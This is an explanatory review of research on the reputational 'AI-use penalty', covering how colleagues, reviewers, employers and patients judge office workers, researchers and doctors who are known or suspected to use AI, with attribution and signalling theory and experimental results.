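# The reputational cost of visible AI help at work and in research

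## Why help from a machine can lower the opinion of a person

The AI-use penalty is the drop in people's opinion of a person, or of that person's work, caused by the belief that the person used AI. The competence penalty is the part that affects judgments of ability. Researchers have looked for both in offices, software companies, freelance markets, publishing and science, mostly since late 2022, when ChatGPT made fluent text available to nearly everyone. Doctors who consulted diagnostic software had experienced something similar well before then. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Jessica Reif, a doctoral candidate at Duke University, took up the subject after employees told her that they hesitated to use AI for social reasons, though they had no particular complaint about the output.

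Suppose a conference sends the same research paper to two reviewers, but only one copy includes an AI-use statement, which says that the authors drafted the text with a language model. The reviewer who sees the statement scores the paper half a point lower and thinks less of the authors. If the two reviewers are otherwise alike, the statement caused the difference. It is harder to determine whether that reviewer reasoned badly, and the answer is different for the score than for the opinion of the authors.

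A reviewer may find a paper sound and still think its authors less clever for having needed AI help, or think them clever but lazy or not quite honest. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* (Dupree and Liang, 2026), a theoretical comment without data of its own, divides the doubts about a writer into capability (whether the writer has the skill on display), credibility (whether the writer is a source to trust) and authenticity (whether the writing is in the writer's own voice). A study that measures only trust can therefore miss a change in perceived ability, and vice versa.

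### Disclosure, exposure and suspicion

The authors disclosed their AI use to the first reviewer. If they had kept quiet and a colleague had then exposed them by finding a chatbot's stock phrase in the manuscript, the reviewer would have had to judge the concealment as well as the AI use. In thirteen experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Exposure by a third party damaged trust even more. Schilke called such exposure "the worst possible outcome" for trust in an interview for *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025).

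A reader can suspect AI help without a disclosure statement or proof. The second reviewer, with the clean copy, may decide that the prose sounds like a chatbot, and may be wrong. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that readers of research summaries look for such signs even when nobody has mentioned AI, and *"Is This Book AI-Generated?"* (2026) examines the same habit among Amazon customers reviewing books that carry no AI label. The second study also cites earlier work in which readers distrusted AI-written text mainly when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing, and scientific publishing now contains such a mix.

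### Dividing the credit

Attribution theory, a branch of social psychology, deals with how people decide what caused an event or an action. One of its oldest ideas is discounting, which the psychologist Harold Kelley set out in the early 1970s. It holds that people give a cause less weight when other plausible causes are present (Kelley, quoted in DiVitto and McArthur, 1978). *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) gives the example of a wet lawn. You find the grass wet in the morning and conclude that your new sprinkler worked. Then you read that it rained overnight, and you become less sure that it did.

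Either the author's ability or help from AI could explain a good paper, so observers who learn that the author used AI have less reason to credit the author's ability. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, based their predictions on this theory. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, they found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive lower ratings of competence and motivation. Colleagues can see that someone used AI and can see the result, but as Wu and Jiao (2026) point out in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, they rarely see the user writing prompts, discarding bad answers, and checking and correcting the rest. Observers who can't see this work are likely to credit it to the machine.

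Psychologists have argued for decades over whether observers take away too much or too little credit when something other than the person's ability could explain a result. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick tried to settle the standard in 1995. As Khemlani and Oppenheimer summarise it, the right amount depends on how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the result, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are. AI has most changed the reliability of the alternative cause. A language model can write a good exam answer by itself, which a spelling checker cannot, so an observer can infer less from the answer about the person who handed it in. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which AI-written answers went almost entirely undetected and outscored those of the real students.

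AI help can cancel the credit that a good paper earned for its author, but it gives no reason by itself to think the author less able than an author you know nothing about. Similarly, if wet grass made you suspect the sprinkler and you then learn that it rained, your confidence in the sprinkler should return to where it stood before you saw the grass, and no lower. You would rate the author below an unknown one only if you also believed that weaker authors are the ones who turn to AI.

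Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, told participants about a second possible cause of an event. Their belief in the first cause fell only when they heard that the second had definitely played a part. If people treat AI the same way, knowing in general that writers have access to it will do little harm to a given writer's reputation, but a plain admission will do more. In line with this, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that readers still formed overly positive impressions of people from their written messages even though AI use was widespread. The suspicious Amazon customer differs from these readers because that customer has already settled on AI as the explanation for one particular book.

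### What a good paper proves

Economists reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In Michael Spence's 1973 signalling theory, a piece of work is evidence of ability only if less able people find it harder to produce. A cover letter written for a specific job used to be such evidence because it took time and some skill to write. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models what happens when AI saves everyone effort but saves less able people more of it. The letter becomes easier to imitate, and the difference in effort that made it informative shrinks.

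Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of 200 authors are able. Without AI, 80% of the able authors and 20% of the others write a good paper. That gives 80 good papers from able authors and 20 from the rest, so a reader holding a good paper can be 80% confident that an able author wrote it. If everyone uses AI and the rates rise to 90% and 70%, the number of good papers rises from 100 to 160. But 70 of them come from the less able group, so the reader's confidence drops to 90 out of 160, or 56%.

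| What the reader of a good paper knows (illustration) | Good papers by able authors | Good papers by others | Chance that the author is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author worked unaided | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| The author used AI, as everyone does | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| Half of each group used AI, and the reader cannot tell who | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| The author used AI, as do 30% of able authors and 70% of the others | 27 | 49 | 36% |

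The reviewer who thinks less of the authors after reading the AI-use statement may be making a reasonable inference. The calculation requires neither prejudice against AI nor a belief that the paper is bad. The third row shows the effect of general suspicion when readers reason correctly. An author who used no AI gets 65% instead of the 80% that the work deserves, while one who used it without disclosing it gets 65% instead of 56%. In the last row, a good paper written with AI lowers the reader's estimate of the author below the initial 50%, purely because of who tends to use the tool.

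Admitting to AI use can lower others' opinion of a person if less able people use AI more. In the model of Vaccari's *AI and the Market for Signals*, the most able workers buy no AI output, so admitting to AI use would show that a person is not among them. Unless AI is very cheap, they work harder than before to stay ahead of those who buy it. They can also offer evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. Where nearly everyone uses AI, admitting to it reveals almost nothing about ability, which may be why *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) detected no penalty among programmers.

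Written work has become weaker evidence about a worker in at least one job market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring predicted who would finish the job successfully, so employers had good reason to pay for it. After language models spread, it stopped predicting that, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. In a simulation of the older market without the written signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

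Research papers show a related pattern. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without statistical traces of AI, but a worse chance among papers with them. Kusumegi and colleagues interpret this as fluent prose covering weak science. They may well be right, but their measure of quality depends on the judgment of editors and reviewers. If reviewers mark down prose that sounds like a chatbot, the correlation could turn negative even if the science is no different.

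Reviewers have changed what they reward. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined 124,615 human reviews from 2018 to 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. At the start of that period, a one-standard-deviation increase in an abstract's use of long general-purpose words was associated with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By the end, the figure was −0.015, which is close to zero. Because the papers had also changed, Zheng used a fixed comparison, a set of reviews that one family of language models wrote in early 2025 for papers from every year. In those reviews, the association barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. Human reviewers seem to have stopped giving credit for elaborate wording because it no longer took any effort. The change applied to all authors, whether or not they had used AI, and did not depend on disclosure.

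### Marking down the work itself

None of this justifies a lower score for the paper. A correct proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, and a reader who can check it has no need to guess from the author's methods. Reviewers have a partial excuse, because they seldom rerun an experiment or look up every citation, and for what they have not checked they rely on their belief about how carefully the authors worked. If they think that AI users are careless, that will affect the score. The excuse weakens as more of the work can be checked, and it hardly applies to ten lines of code.

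Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would punish others for using a language model even when the results were the same. Paid participants counted emojis in five grids, and some of them could press a button to see a language model's answer. A second group, 491 people in the UK, then judged counters who all had perfect scores and had earned the same £1 bonus. Each judge had 40 pence and could spend some of it to destroy a counter's bonus. Every penny spent destroyed five pence, and nobody gained from it. The judges destroyed about 10% of the bonus of counters who had no access to AI, 14% for those who had used it on one grid, and 36% for those who had used it on all five.

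Everyone could see that the frog counts were correct, so doubts about the quality of the work cannot explain the penalty. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that people think a reward should follow effort, and resent it when it does not. But the judges were fining a person, which is different from grading a paper, and counting emoji is far from research.

In the same experiment, the judges seemed slightly suspicious of counters who said they had not used AI. For some counters, the judges saw only a self-report of AI use. Those who reported none lost 11.5% of their bonus, compared with 9.7% for those the judges knew had used none. The gap is small, and the design probably enlarged it, because the counters had to say whether they had used AI and the judges saw their denials alongside other people's admissions.

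Perceived lack of effort is one of several explanations. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* found that people who used AI for personal messages came across as less caring and less authentic as well as lazier, even when they finished the message themselves and were open about the help. Using AI for practical tasks such as writing code drew far less criticism. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether observers see the conduct as proper for the role. All these explanations rest on norms, which can shift as a practice becomes ordinary. In the emoji experiment, for example, judges who often used language models themselves raised their fines less steeply. But the inference about ability holds as long as AI narrows the gap between what more and less able people can produce, even if everyone comes to accept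 the tool.

### How to test for a penalty

An identical-work experiment can measure the penalty for using AI. All the judges rate the same work, but they are randomly assigned different accounts of how it was made. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Hou, 2025) describes a clear example, in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code, which some believed a colleague had written with AI and others without. Two reviewers would not be enough, since one may just be harsher, but with enough judges the harsh ones are spread roughly evenly across the groups, and a remaining difference in the average rating comes from the account they read. Comparing real AI users with everyone else would not reveal the penalty, because the two groups may differ in ability and turn in different work.

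Attribution theory predicts that people lose credit for any help they receive, so comparing AI help only with no help mixes the effect of AI with the effect of help in general. In one experiment with 1,203 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, therefore included employees who had help from a source other than AI. Participants judged the AI users to be less competent and lazier than those employees too, so something about AI in particular lowered their opinion.

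Studies use different rating scales, so researchers often report the effect size d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a drop from 6.0 to 5.7 is a d of 0.2, which counts as small, and a drop to 5.25 is a d of 0.5, which counts as medium. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings are bell-shaped, there is about a 64% chance that a randomly chosen judge who did not see the label gives a higher score than one who did, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. For a paper near the acceptance line, a small effect may be enough to matter.

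Many of these studies are preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it hard to try twenty analyses and publish the one that worked. Researchers can still change their plans, but readers can see the changes. For example, Niszczota and Grützner had planned to drop anyone who failed either of two attention checks. When 44.9% of participants failed one of the checks, they decided that check was too hard and dropped only those who failed both. They reported the change and ran the analysis both ways, with qualitatively the same results.

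The design is clean but limited, because judges usually read only a vignette, a short invented description of a person, while real colleagues know much more. To extend the earlier illustration, suppose a reader has worked with an author for years and is 95% sure that the author is able. A good unaided paper raises that to about 99%, and a good paper written with AI raises it to about 96%. The difference is less than three percentage points, compared with twenty-four for the stranger. If the competence penalty is mostly inference, experiments on strangers will overstate it for close colleagues and be more accurate for a job applicant or an unknown author. Resentment over unearned reward may not fade with acquaintance.

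Ratings in an experiment also tend to have no consequences for the rater or the person rated, and the AI label may be more noticeable there than an AI-use statement among a paper's closing notes. Field studies avoid these problems but make it harder to isolate the cause. Wu and Jiao surveyed coworkers in two waves, with 375 responses in all, and found that those who saw a colleague as working more closely with AI gave that colleague less help. The survey covered real working relationships, but it cannot exclude that these colleagues did put in less effort, or that people who work with AI seem to need less help. To investigate the cause, Wu and Jiao added an experiment, which again relied on invented scenarios.

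## Doctors who consult a computer

Doctors worried that computers would hurt their reputations long before computers could diagnose much. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* cites a 1970 remark that physicians were wary of formal decision aids because they saw such aids as a threat to their jobs and professional stature. MYCIN, a well-known program from the 1970s, used hand-written rules to recommend treatments for infectious diseases, and it had trouble gaining clinicians' acceptance.

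Doctors have some reason to fear that patients will think less of them for consulting a computer. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments on diagnostic support systems, programs that help a doctor reach a diagnosis. Students imagined themselves as patients with a possible ankle fracture or, in another experiment, a possible blood clot in a deep vein. They read about a doctor who used no system, an unspecified system, or a system developed at a prestigious medical centre, and then rated the visit on five criteria, chiefly the doctor's diagnostic ability. A further experiment made the same three-way comparison with 74 real patients in a clinic waiting room, only about 25 per version.

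In every experiment, participants rated the unaided doctor's diagnostic ability highest. The gap remained even when the program came from a prestigious source, which suggests that participants were not only doubting the quality of an unknown program.

The remaining experiment used 131 third- and fourth-year medical students. Some read about a doctor who followed the program's recommendation, others about one who overruled it by treating more or less aggressively. Again, the students rated the unaided doctor highest. If they had simply divided credit between doctor and program, the doctor who overruled it would have kept most of the credit, because she had plainly used her own judgment. Perhaps the students thought she had overruled good advice, in which case she lost standing for a different reason from the doctor who followed it.

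### A machine or a colleague

*Ratings of physicians relying on experts versus physicians relying on decision aids* (Probst, Shaffer and colleagues, 2008) compared doctors who consulted a computer with doctors who consulted a human expert. Participants rated a doctor who used a computer lower than an unaided doctor for diagnostic ability, professionalism and overall satisfaction. They rated a doctor who asked a human expert for a second opinion about the same as an unaided one. Discounting alone does not explain this difference, because it should reduce a doctor's credit equally for either kind of help.

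*Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013) reported the same pattern. According to *Patient respect drops when doctors diagnose with computer* (O'Reilly, 2013), the researchers surveyed 543 college students, who rated the computer-assisted doctor about 10% lower, much as participants in earlier studies had. "It was just the computerized piece that bothered them," Victoria Shaffer told O'Reilly. The students rated the doctor who consulted a specialist virtually the same as the one who needed no help.

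The reason the computer bothered them is less clear. Shaffer suggested that it intrudes on a human relationship and makes the doctor seem distracted. Her team found that participants' attitudes towards statistics did not predict their reaction, which counts against a general dislike of calculation as the cause. But participants with a more internal locus of control, who believed more strongly that their health depended on their own actions, liked unaided care more and computer-aided care less, perhaps because a patient can argue with a doctor but not with a program.

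Patients may think less of a doctor who uses a computer even if machines don't make them uncomfortable. Good and bad doctors alike consult specialists, and knowing when and whom to ask is part of the job. If patients assume that mainly weaker doctors need a computer, they would treat using one as evidence of weakness, but not phoning a colleague. None of these experiments measured what participants believed about who uses decision aids, so they cannot separate this inference from discomfort with machines.

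Other experiments show that patients do divide responsibility between the doctor and the machine, which can help the doctor. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) describes work by Pezzo and Pezzo in which psychology students read about a decision aid that was right more often than doctors in general. The students thought less of a correct diagnostic decision when the doctor had followed the aid than when the story mentioned no aid. But if the doctor missed the diagnosis and the patient was harmed, they judged a doctor who had followed the aid less negligent. In a later study, mock jurors also rated a doctor who had followed wrong advice more favourably than one who had ignored correct advice.

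Doctors appear to risk little of their reputation for competence by not consulting a diagnostic aid. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues told half of their participants that an aid had been available but that the doctor never consulted it. This had no significant effect on how competent participants thought the doctor was, whether the outcome was good or bad. On this evidence, doctors concerned only with looking competent have a reason not to consult the aid, although those worried about being sued have a reason to consult it and follow its advice.

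Nurek and Kostopoulou found the public more accepting in an experiment with 730 UK adults. Each read about a family doctor who consulted an "NHS-approved computer program" about a patient with stomach pain and constipation. Before learning the diagnosis, participants were 14 to 20 points more satisfied on a 100-point scale, depending on the kind of test, when the doctor followed the program's advice to order one. Only about 6% thought doctors should never use such programs. The experiment shows that patients want a doctor who has consulted the program to follow its advice, but it doesn't show how they would have rated an unaided doctor, because every doctor in it used the program.

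### What clinicians think of a colleague who uses AI

In August and September 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a large American hospital system, read about a doctor who assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended a new drug to lower blood sugar. The clinicians included 178 physicians. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* describes three versions of the case, all with the same recommendation. The doctor used no AI, relied on generative AI as the main aid to the decision, or used it only to verify the decision.

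On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the unaided doctor's clinical skill at 5.93, the doctor who verified with AI at 4.99 and the doctor who relied on it at 3.79. Their ratings of overall competence were almost the same, at 5.99, 4.94 and 3.71. Both ratings fell a little under half as much when AI was presented as a check as when the doctor relied on it. The published averages and standard deviations imply an effect size d of about 0.6 for checking with AI and about 1.5 for relying on it, which is very large for this literature.

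The measure of clinical skill averaged two answers, one about how the doctor managed the patient and one about whether the new drug was appropriate. The answers were closely correlated, so the clinicians very probably marked down the drug choice as well as the doctor, even though the choice never changed and they were better able than most people to judge it on its merits.

It is harder to explain why using AI to check a decision would hurt a doctor's reputation, since the doctor has already made the decision. Some clinicians may not have believed that the AI only confirmed what the doctor had decided. Others may have thought that a capable doctor would not need to check a routine choice. Diabetes management is routine, and needing help with it suggests more about a doctor's ability than needing help with a rare disease would. Yang and colleagues tested only one case, so they could not compare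 routine and rare conditions.

The clinicians saw some value in the technology. They rated its usefulness for an accurate assessment at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and the usefulness of a version customised for Johns Hopkins at 4.96. Respondents were volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole staff. A penalty of this size among peers could still hurt specialists, who often get patients through other clinicians' referrals.

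### Advertising it to patients

The public reacts more mildly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements did not mention AI, while others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctors from 1 to 5.

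| Use of AI in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

For competence, the effect size d ranged from 0.16 for administrative AI to 0.30 for AI in treatment. For willingness to book an appointment, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.41. The three kinds of AI use did not differ significantly. The result for administration is hard to explain as people dividing credit between doctor and software, because paperwork software doesn't contribute to a diagnosis and the advertisements didn't describe one. People seem to have drawn a broader conclusion about the kind of doctor who uses AI. Reis and colleagues suggest several possible worries, including less time with the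 doctor, data protection and rising costs.

*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with a larger set of advertisements. The 1,030 participants, all American adults, each saw three doctors, one White, one Black and one Asian. For some participants all three doctors used AI tools for diagnosis and therapy, and for the rest all three said they never did. Participants judged the AI users less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book with them, recommend them or follow their treatment plans. They would also travel less far, pay less and wait fewer days to see these doctors.

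A rough conversion of the published statistics gives a d of about 0.4 for warmth, 0.5 for competence and a little over 0.5 for booking. These effects are larger than those from the year before, but the comparison group had changed to doctors who announce that they never use AI. Such doctors may attract patients who dislike AI, so the gap can combine a penalty for using it with a bonus for refusing it. Averaging each person's ratings over three doctors also removes some noise, which makes d larger. The 2025 comparison with doctors who did not mention AI is the better guide to what a doctor loses by mentioning it.

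The doctor's gender, age and race did not significantly change the penalty after correction for the number of tests. The participant's age did seem to matter, and those under 45 reacted more strongly to AI on every measure except the wish for a second opinion. Reis and colleagues had not planned this analysis and treat it as a lead for future work. They suggest that younger people may know the technology's limits better.

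### Who makes the diagnosis

Advertisements leave readers to imagine what the AI does. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) described it to participants in the two preregistered experiments of *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. First 489 and then 570 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor who worked alone, used AI that highlighted features in retinal images, or used AI that also suggested a preliminary diagnosis.

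In the first experiment, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 for the doctor working alone, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Only the suggested diagnosis produced a significant drop. The second experiment also varied the order of work. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together, trust was 4.87, compared with 5.17 for the doctor working alone. When the doctor formed an independent view before looking at the suggestion, trust was 5.35, so the drop disappeared. Highlighting raised trust to about 5.5, above the level for the doctor working alone.

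This fits an older finding from outside medicine. Palmeira and Spassova (2015), in *Consumer reactions to professionals who use decision aids*, argued from three online experiments that customers object to a decision aid only when it replaces a professional's judgment, and may welcome one combined with that judgment. The Johns Hopkins clinicians were harsher and penalised even a doctor who used AI only as a check. But they were rating skill, while the German participants were mostly rating whether they could rely on the outcome, and a second opinion can make a decision safer without making the doctor look more skilled.

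Patients with a regular doctor may care even less about AI use. In focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), participants generally said that it would not change their opinion of their doctor, and many took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. Some mentioned relationships built over years. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because people are poor at predicting their reactions to things they have not yet experienced, but it fits the expectation that the penalty shrinks when people know each other.

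### An old reaction to a new tool?

The competence penalty for doctors who consult a computer is at least fifteen years older than ChatGPT. In studies from 2007 and 2025, participants judged strangers in short invented scenarios and thought a doctor less able for using a computer to reach a decision. Medical training did not remove this reaction in either period. The penalty therefore cannot come only from complaints about chatbots, such as invented citations and plagiarism.

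The reaction depends on what the tool does, however. The German patients accepted software that marked up an image but objected to software that named the disease, unless the doctor had made a diagnosis first. They minded a machine taking over the judgment they expected from the doctor. Generative AI can take over much more of that judgment than a 2007 program for ankle fractures could, so the same reaction may now apply to far more of a doctor's work. The large drop at Johns Hopkins would fit that explanation, but the studies differ too much in their scales and cases to establish that the penalty has grown.

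The age pattern is the clearest difference. In 2013 Shaffer told O'Reilly that the effect was likely to be larger among the students' parents and grandparents. In the 2026 analysis, however, younger people reacted more strongly. Many of the students she surveyed would have been in their thirties by then, which puts them in that younger group. If unfamiliarity with computers caused the penalty, people who grew up with them should have lost it. Younger people do not always react this way, though, since the German participants were about 25 on average and did not object to highlighted images.

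The newer medical experiments also lack a comparison with doctors who consult a human expert. The older experiments had one, which let Shaffer and colleagues show that consulting a human did not harm the doctor's reputation. Without it, the ratings from the Johns Hopkins clinicians and the readers of the advertisements cannot show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

### The penalty and the accuracy of the machine

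Bad tools alone cannot explain the penalty. By 2008, when Probst and colleagues wrote, computer-based aids had already reduced physicians' errors and hospital admissions. Schaffernak and colleagues review research in which modern AI models match or outperform human experts at image-based decisions in several specialties. Participants in their own study still tended to expect a diagnosis from AI to be worse than a doctor's.

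In the 2025 advertisements, diagnostic AI reduced readers' willingness to book (d = 0.40) more than it reduced the doctor's perceived competence (d = 0.22). Willingness to book should hold up better if patients expect the AI to improve their care. They can reasonably think that a doctor who relies on an excellent program has less skill of her own and still want to be her patient, because they benefit from both the doctor and the program. Readers either did not believe that the AI would improve their care or cared more about something else, such as the doctor's attention.

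Many of the German participants feared that a doctor would defer to the program when it was wrong. Better software does not settle this worry, because testing a program alone does not show how often doctors follow its mistakes. Asking doctors to commit to a view before seeing the program's advice is a sensible precaution. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which this reduced overreliance on AI advice, though it also gives up some of the time that AI could save.

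The evidence conflicts on whether the penalty leads patients to ignore correct advice, which is the most important question for their health. Readers of the 2026 advertisements were clearly less willing to follow the AI-using doctor's treatment plan. In the German experiments, willingness to follow the advice never fell significantly below the level for a doctor working alone, even where trust did. Those patients had all just heard that something might be wrong with their eyes, which may have mattered more to them than how the doctor found out.

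## Office workers who use AI

In May 2025, Reif and colleagues published four preregistered experiments on office work. One compared AI help with human help, which the newer medical studies did not do. The other three examined what workers expect others to think of them for using AI, whether the penalty affects hiring, and when it shrinks.

### What workers expect

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work. Half the scenarios involved a generative AI tool, and the other half involved an ordinary tool for building dashboards of charts. Participants then rated how their managers and coworkers would see them. Those who imagined using AI expected to come across as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. Dashboard software saves labour too, so a general worry about taking shortcuts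 would have affected both groups.

With about 250 people in each group, the averages have to differ by a d of roughly 0.18 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so an expected penalty that is clear in this sample is at least close to a small effect. *Why New Research Reports AI Use Viewed As "Lazy, Incompetent" By Co-Workers* (Edwards, 2025) reproduces a caption from the paper that lists correlations of 0.53 to 0.88 between the different ratings, ignoring sign, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants may have had one general sense of looking bad, more than separate fears about effort and ability. A supplementary study found the same pattern, according to Neowin's *Using generative AI at work makes co-workers question your competence, study claims*.

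### What others think of them

The second experiment tested whether these fears were justified. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help at all. They rated the AI users as lazier than both other groups, and as less competent, diligent, independent and self-assured.

Readers may react to the particular wording of a single vignette, so Reif and her colleagues wrote 384 versions, which combined the three kinds of help with employees of different ages, genders and occupations. None of these employee attributes changed the penalty. Reif told PsyPost she was surprised, because she had thought readers might judge a 25-year-old differently from someone over 40.

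Using AI hurts an employee's reputation more than getting help from a coworker does. Dataversity's *How Does the Use of AI Impact People's Perceptions of You?* attributes this to a belief that AI gives more help. That would be ordinary discounting, in which people get less credit when they seem to have had more help. But a coworker can also do most of a job, and readers apparently didn't assume that the coworker had done so.

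Another supplementary study, which Neowin describes, varied whether AI use was common or uncommon in the employee's workplace, and found no significant difference in the ratings. If readers objected to AI mainly because it broke office norms, they should have objected less where its use was common. The result fits better with the idea that readers were inferring something about the employee's ability, since that inference does not depend on AI use being rare. However, reading one line in a vignette is different from working in such an office, and readers may have kept applying the norms of their own workplaces.

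### Hiring with money at stake

In the third experiment, 801 people first completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others played managers hiring for the task and considered candidates who used AI either daily or never. The researchers told these managers that their pay would depend on how well the candidate performed.

The managers rated each candidate's fit for the task from 1 to 7 and made a hiring decision. They also reported how often they used AI themselves, on a ten-step scale from "never" to "multiple times per day". Managers who did not use AI were less likely to hire candidates who used it daily, while managers who frequently used AI preferred those candidates.

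The candidates' AI use was a general habit here, so the managers were guessing what kind of person uses AI every day, not dividing the credit for a finished piece of work between a person and a tool. The two groups of managers made conflicting guesses about how daily users would compare with non-users on the same visual task, so at least one group was wrong, even though a mistake could cost them money. Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to set aside a prejudice they know they have, but it doesn't correct one they sincerely believe.

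Experience with AI may reduce the penalty, but the hiring experiment doesn't show that it does. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a summary by Duke's Fuqua School of Business of a podcast with the researchers, advises managers to use AI openly themselves. That may work, because people who use AI regularly know that getting good results takes effort. The judges in the emoji experiment who often used language models were also more lenient. But nobody assigned the managers in the hiring experiment to use AI or avoid it. Frequent users may have liked candidates who resembled them, or may already have been keener on technology. In either case, giving a sceptical manager a chatbot subscription would change little.

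Many workers still answer to people who seldom use AI. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup figure that 30% of American employees use AI in their jobs at least a few times a week.

### When the tool suits the task

In the fourth experiment, 1,006 participants evaluated candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used conventional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants considered the AI users a worse fit for the manual tasks. The penalty disappeared for the digital tasks, and PsyPost reports that AI users seemed slightly better suited to them.

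Dataversity compares this to using a calculator. Few people would think less of someone for using one to multiply 153 by 88, but using one for 153 times 10 looks bad. The comparison fits only loosely, because a chatbot can't help with handwriting, so participants could not have expected the candidate to use AI for an easy job. More likely, they took the habit as a sign that the candidate would be impatient with tedious work.

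The result for emails may also be compatible with the University of Kent's finding that people who use AI for personal messages appear less caring, because the judges had different interests. An employer wants the emails written and sent, while a friend wants to know that the sender thought about the message.

Reif and her colleagues used a mediation analysis in the fourth experiment to test whether perceived laziness explains the penalty. The analysis first estimates how much a candidate's AI use raises their laziness rating, and then how much a higher laziness rating lowers their fit rating when AI use is held constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the penalty explained by perceived laziness, and the rest of the penalty is the direct effect.

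Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI use raises perceived laziness by half a point and that each point of laziness lowers perceived fit by 0.4 points. The indirect effect of AI use on fit, through laziness, is then a loss of 0.2 points. If the direct effect is a loss of 0.3 points for handwriting and a gain of 0.3 for emails, the total effect is a loss of 0.5 points for handwriting and a gain of 0.1 for emails, even though participants think the candidate equally lazy in both tasks.

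AI users seemed lazier, especially to participants who rarely used AI, and the lazier they seemed, the worse their rated fit. Apart from this effect, AI use directly lowered rated fit for manual tasks and raised it for digital ones. Neowin says the gain for digital tasks only partly offset the laziness effect, whereas PsyPost says AI users were rated slightly higher overall for those tasks. Both could be true if the gain only partly offset the effect among participants who seldom used AI but more than offset it among the rest.

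Edwards writes that perceptions of laziness "directly explain" the penalty, but this method can't support so strong a claim. The researchers controlled which candidates used AI, but not how lazy participants thought they were. A participant who generally dislikes a candidate will probably rate them poorly on both laziness and fit, and the analysis will then treat the laziness rating as a cause of the fit rating. Because the ratings moved together so closely in the first experiment, perceived incompetence might have explained the penalty nearly as well in the same analysis. The outcome was also rated fit, so the connection to hiring depends on the third experiment, where managers gave the same kind of rating alongside their decision.

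A stronger test would vary the apparent effort directly, for instance by telling half the participants that the employee spent the time saved on extra work. Reif told PsyPost that evaluators may be making assumptions about what AI users do with the time they save. If they assume the employee finishes early and does nothing, that would explain why people who use AI to get more done look less motivated.

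### Judging a stranger from a few lines

The evaluators in all of these experiments judged strangers from descriptions of a few lines, in which AI use may have been the only unusual fact. Reif told PsyPost that the experiments cannot show how opinions would change about an employee with a long reputation for hard work who starts using AI.

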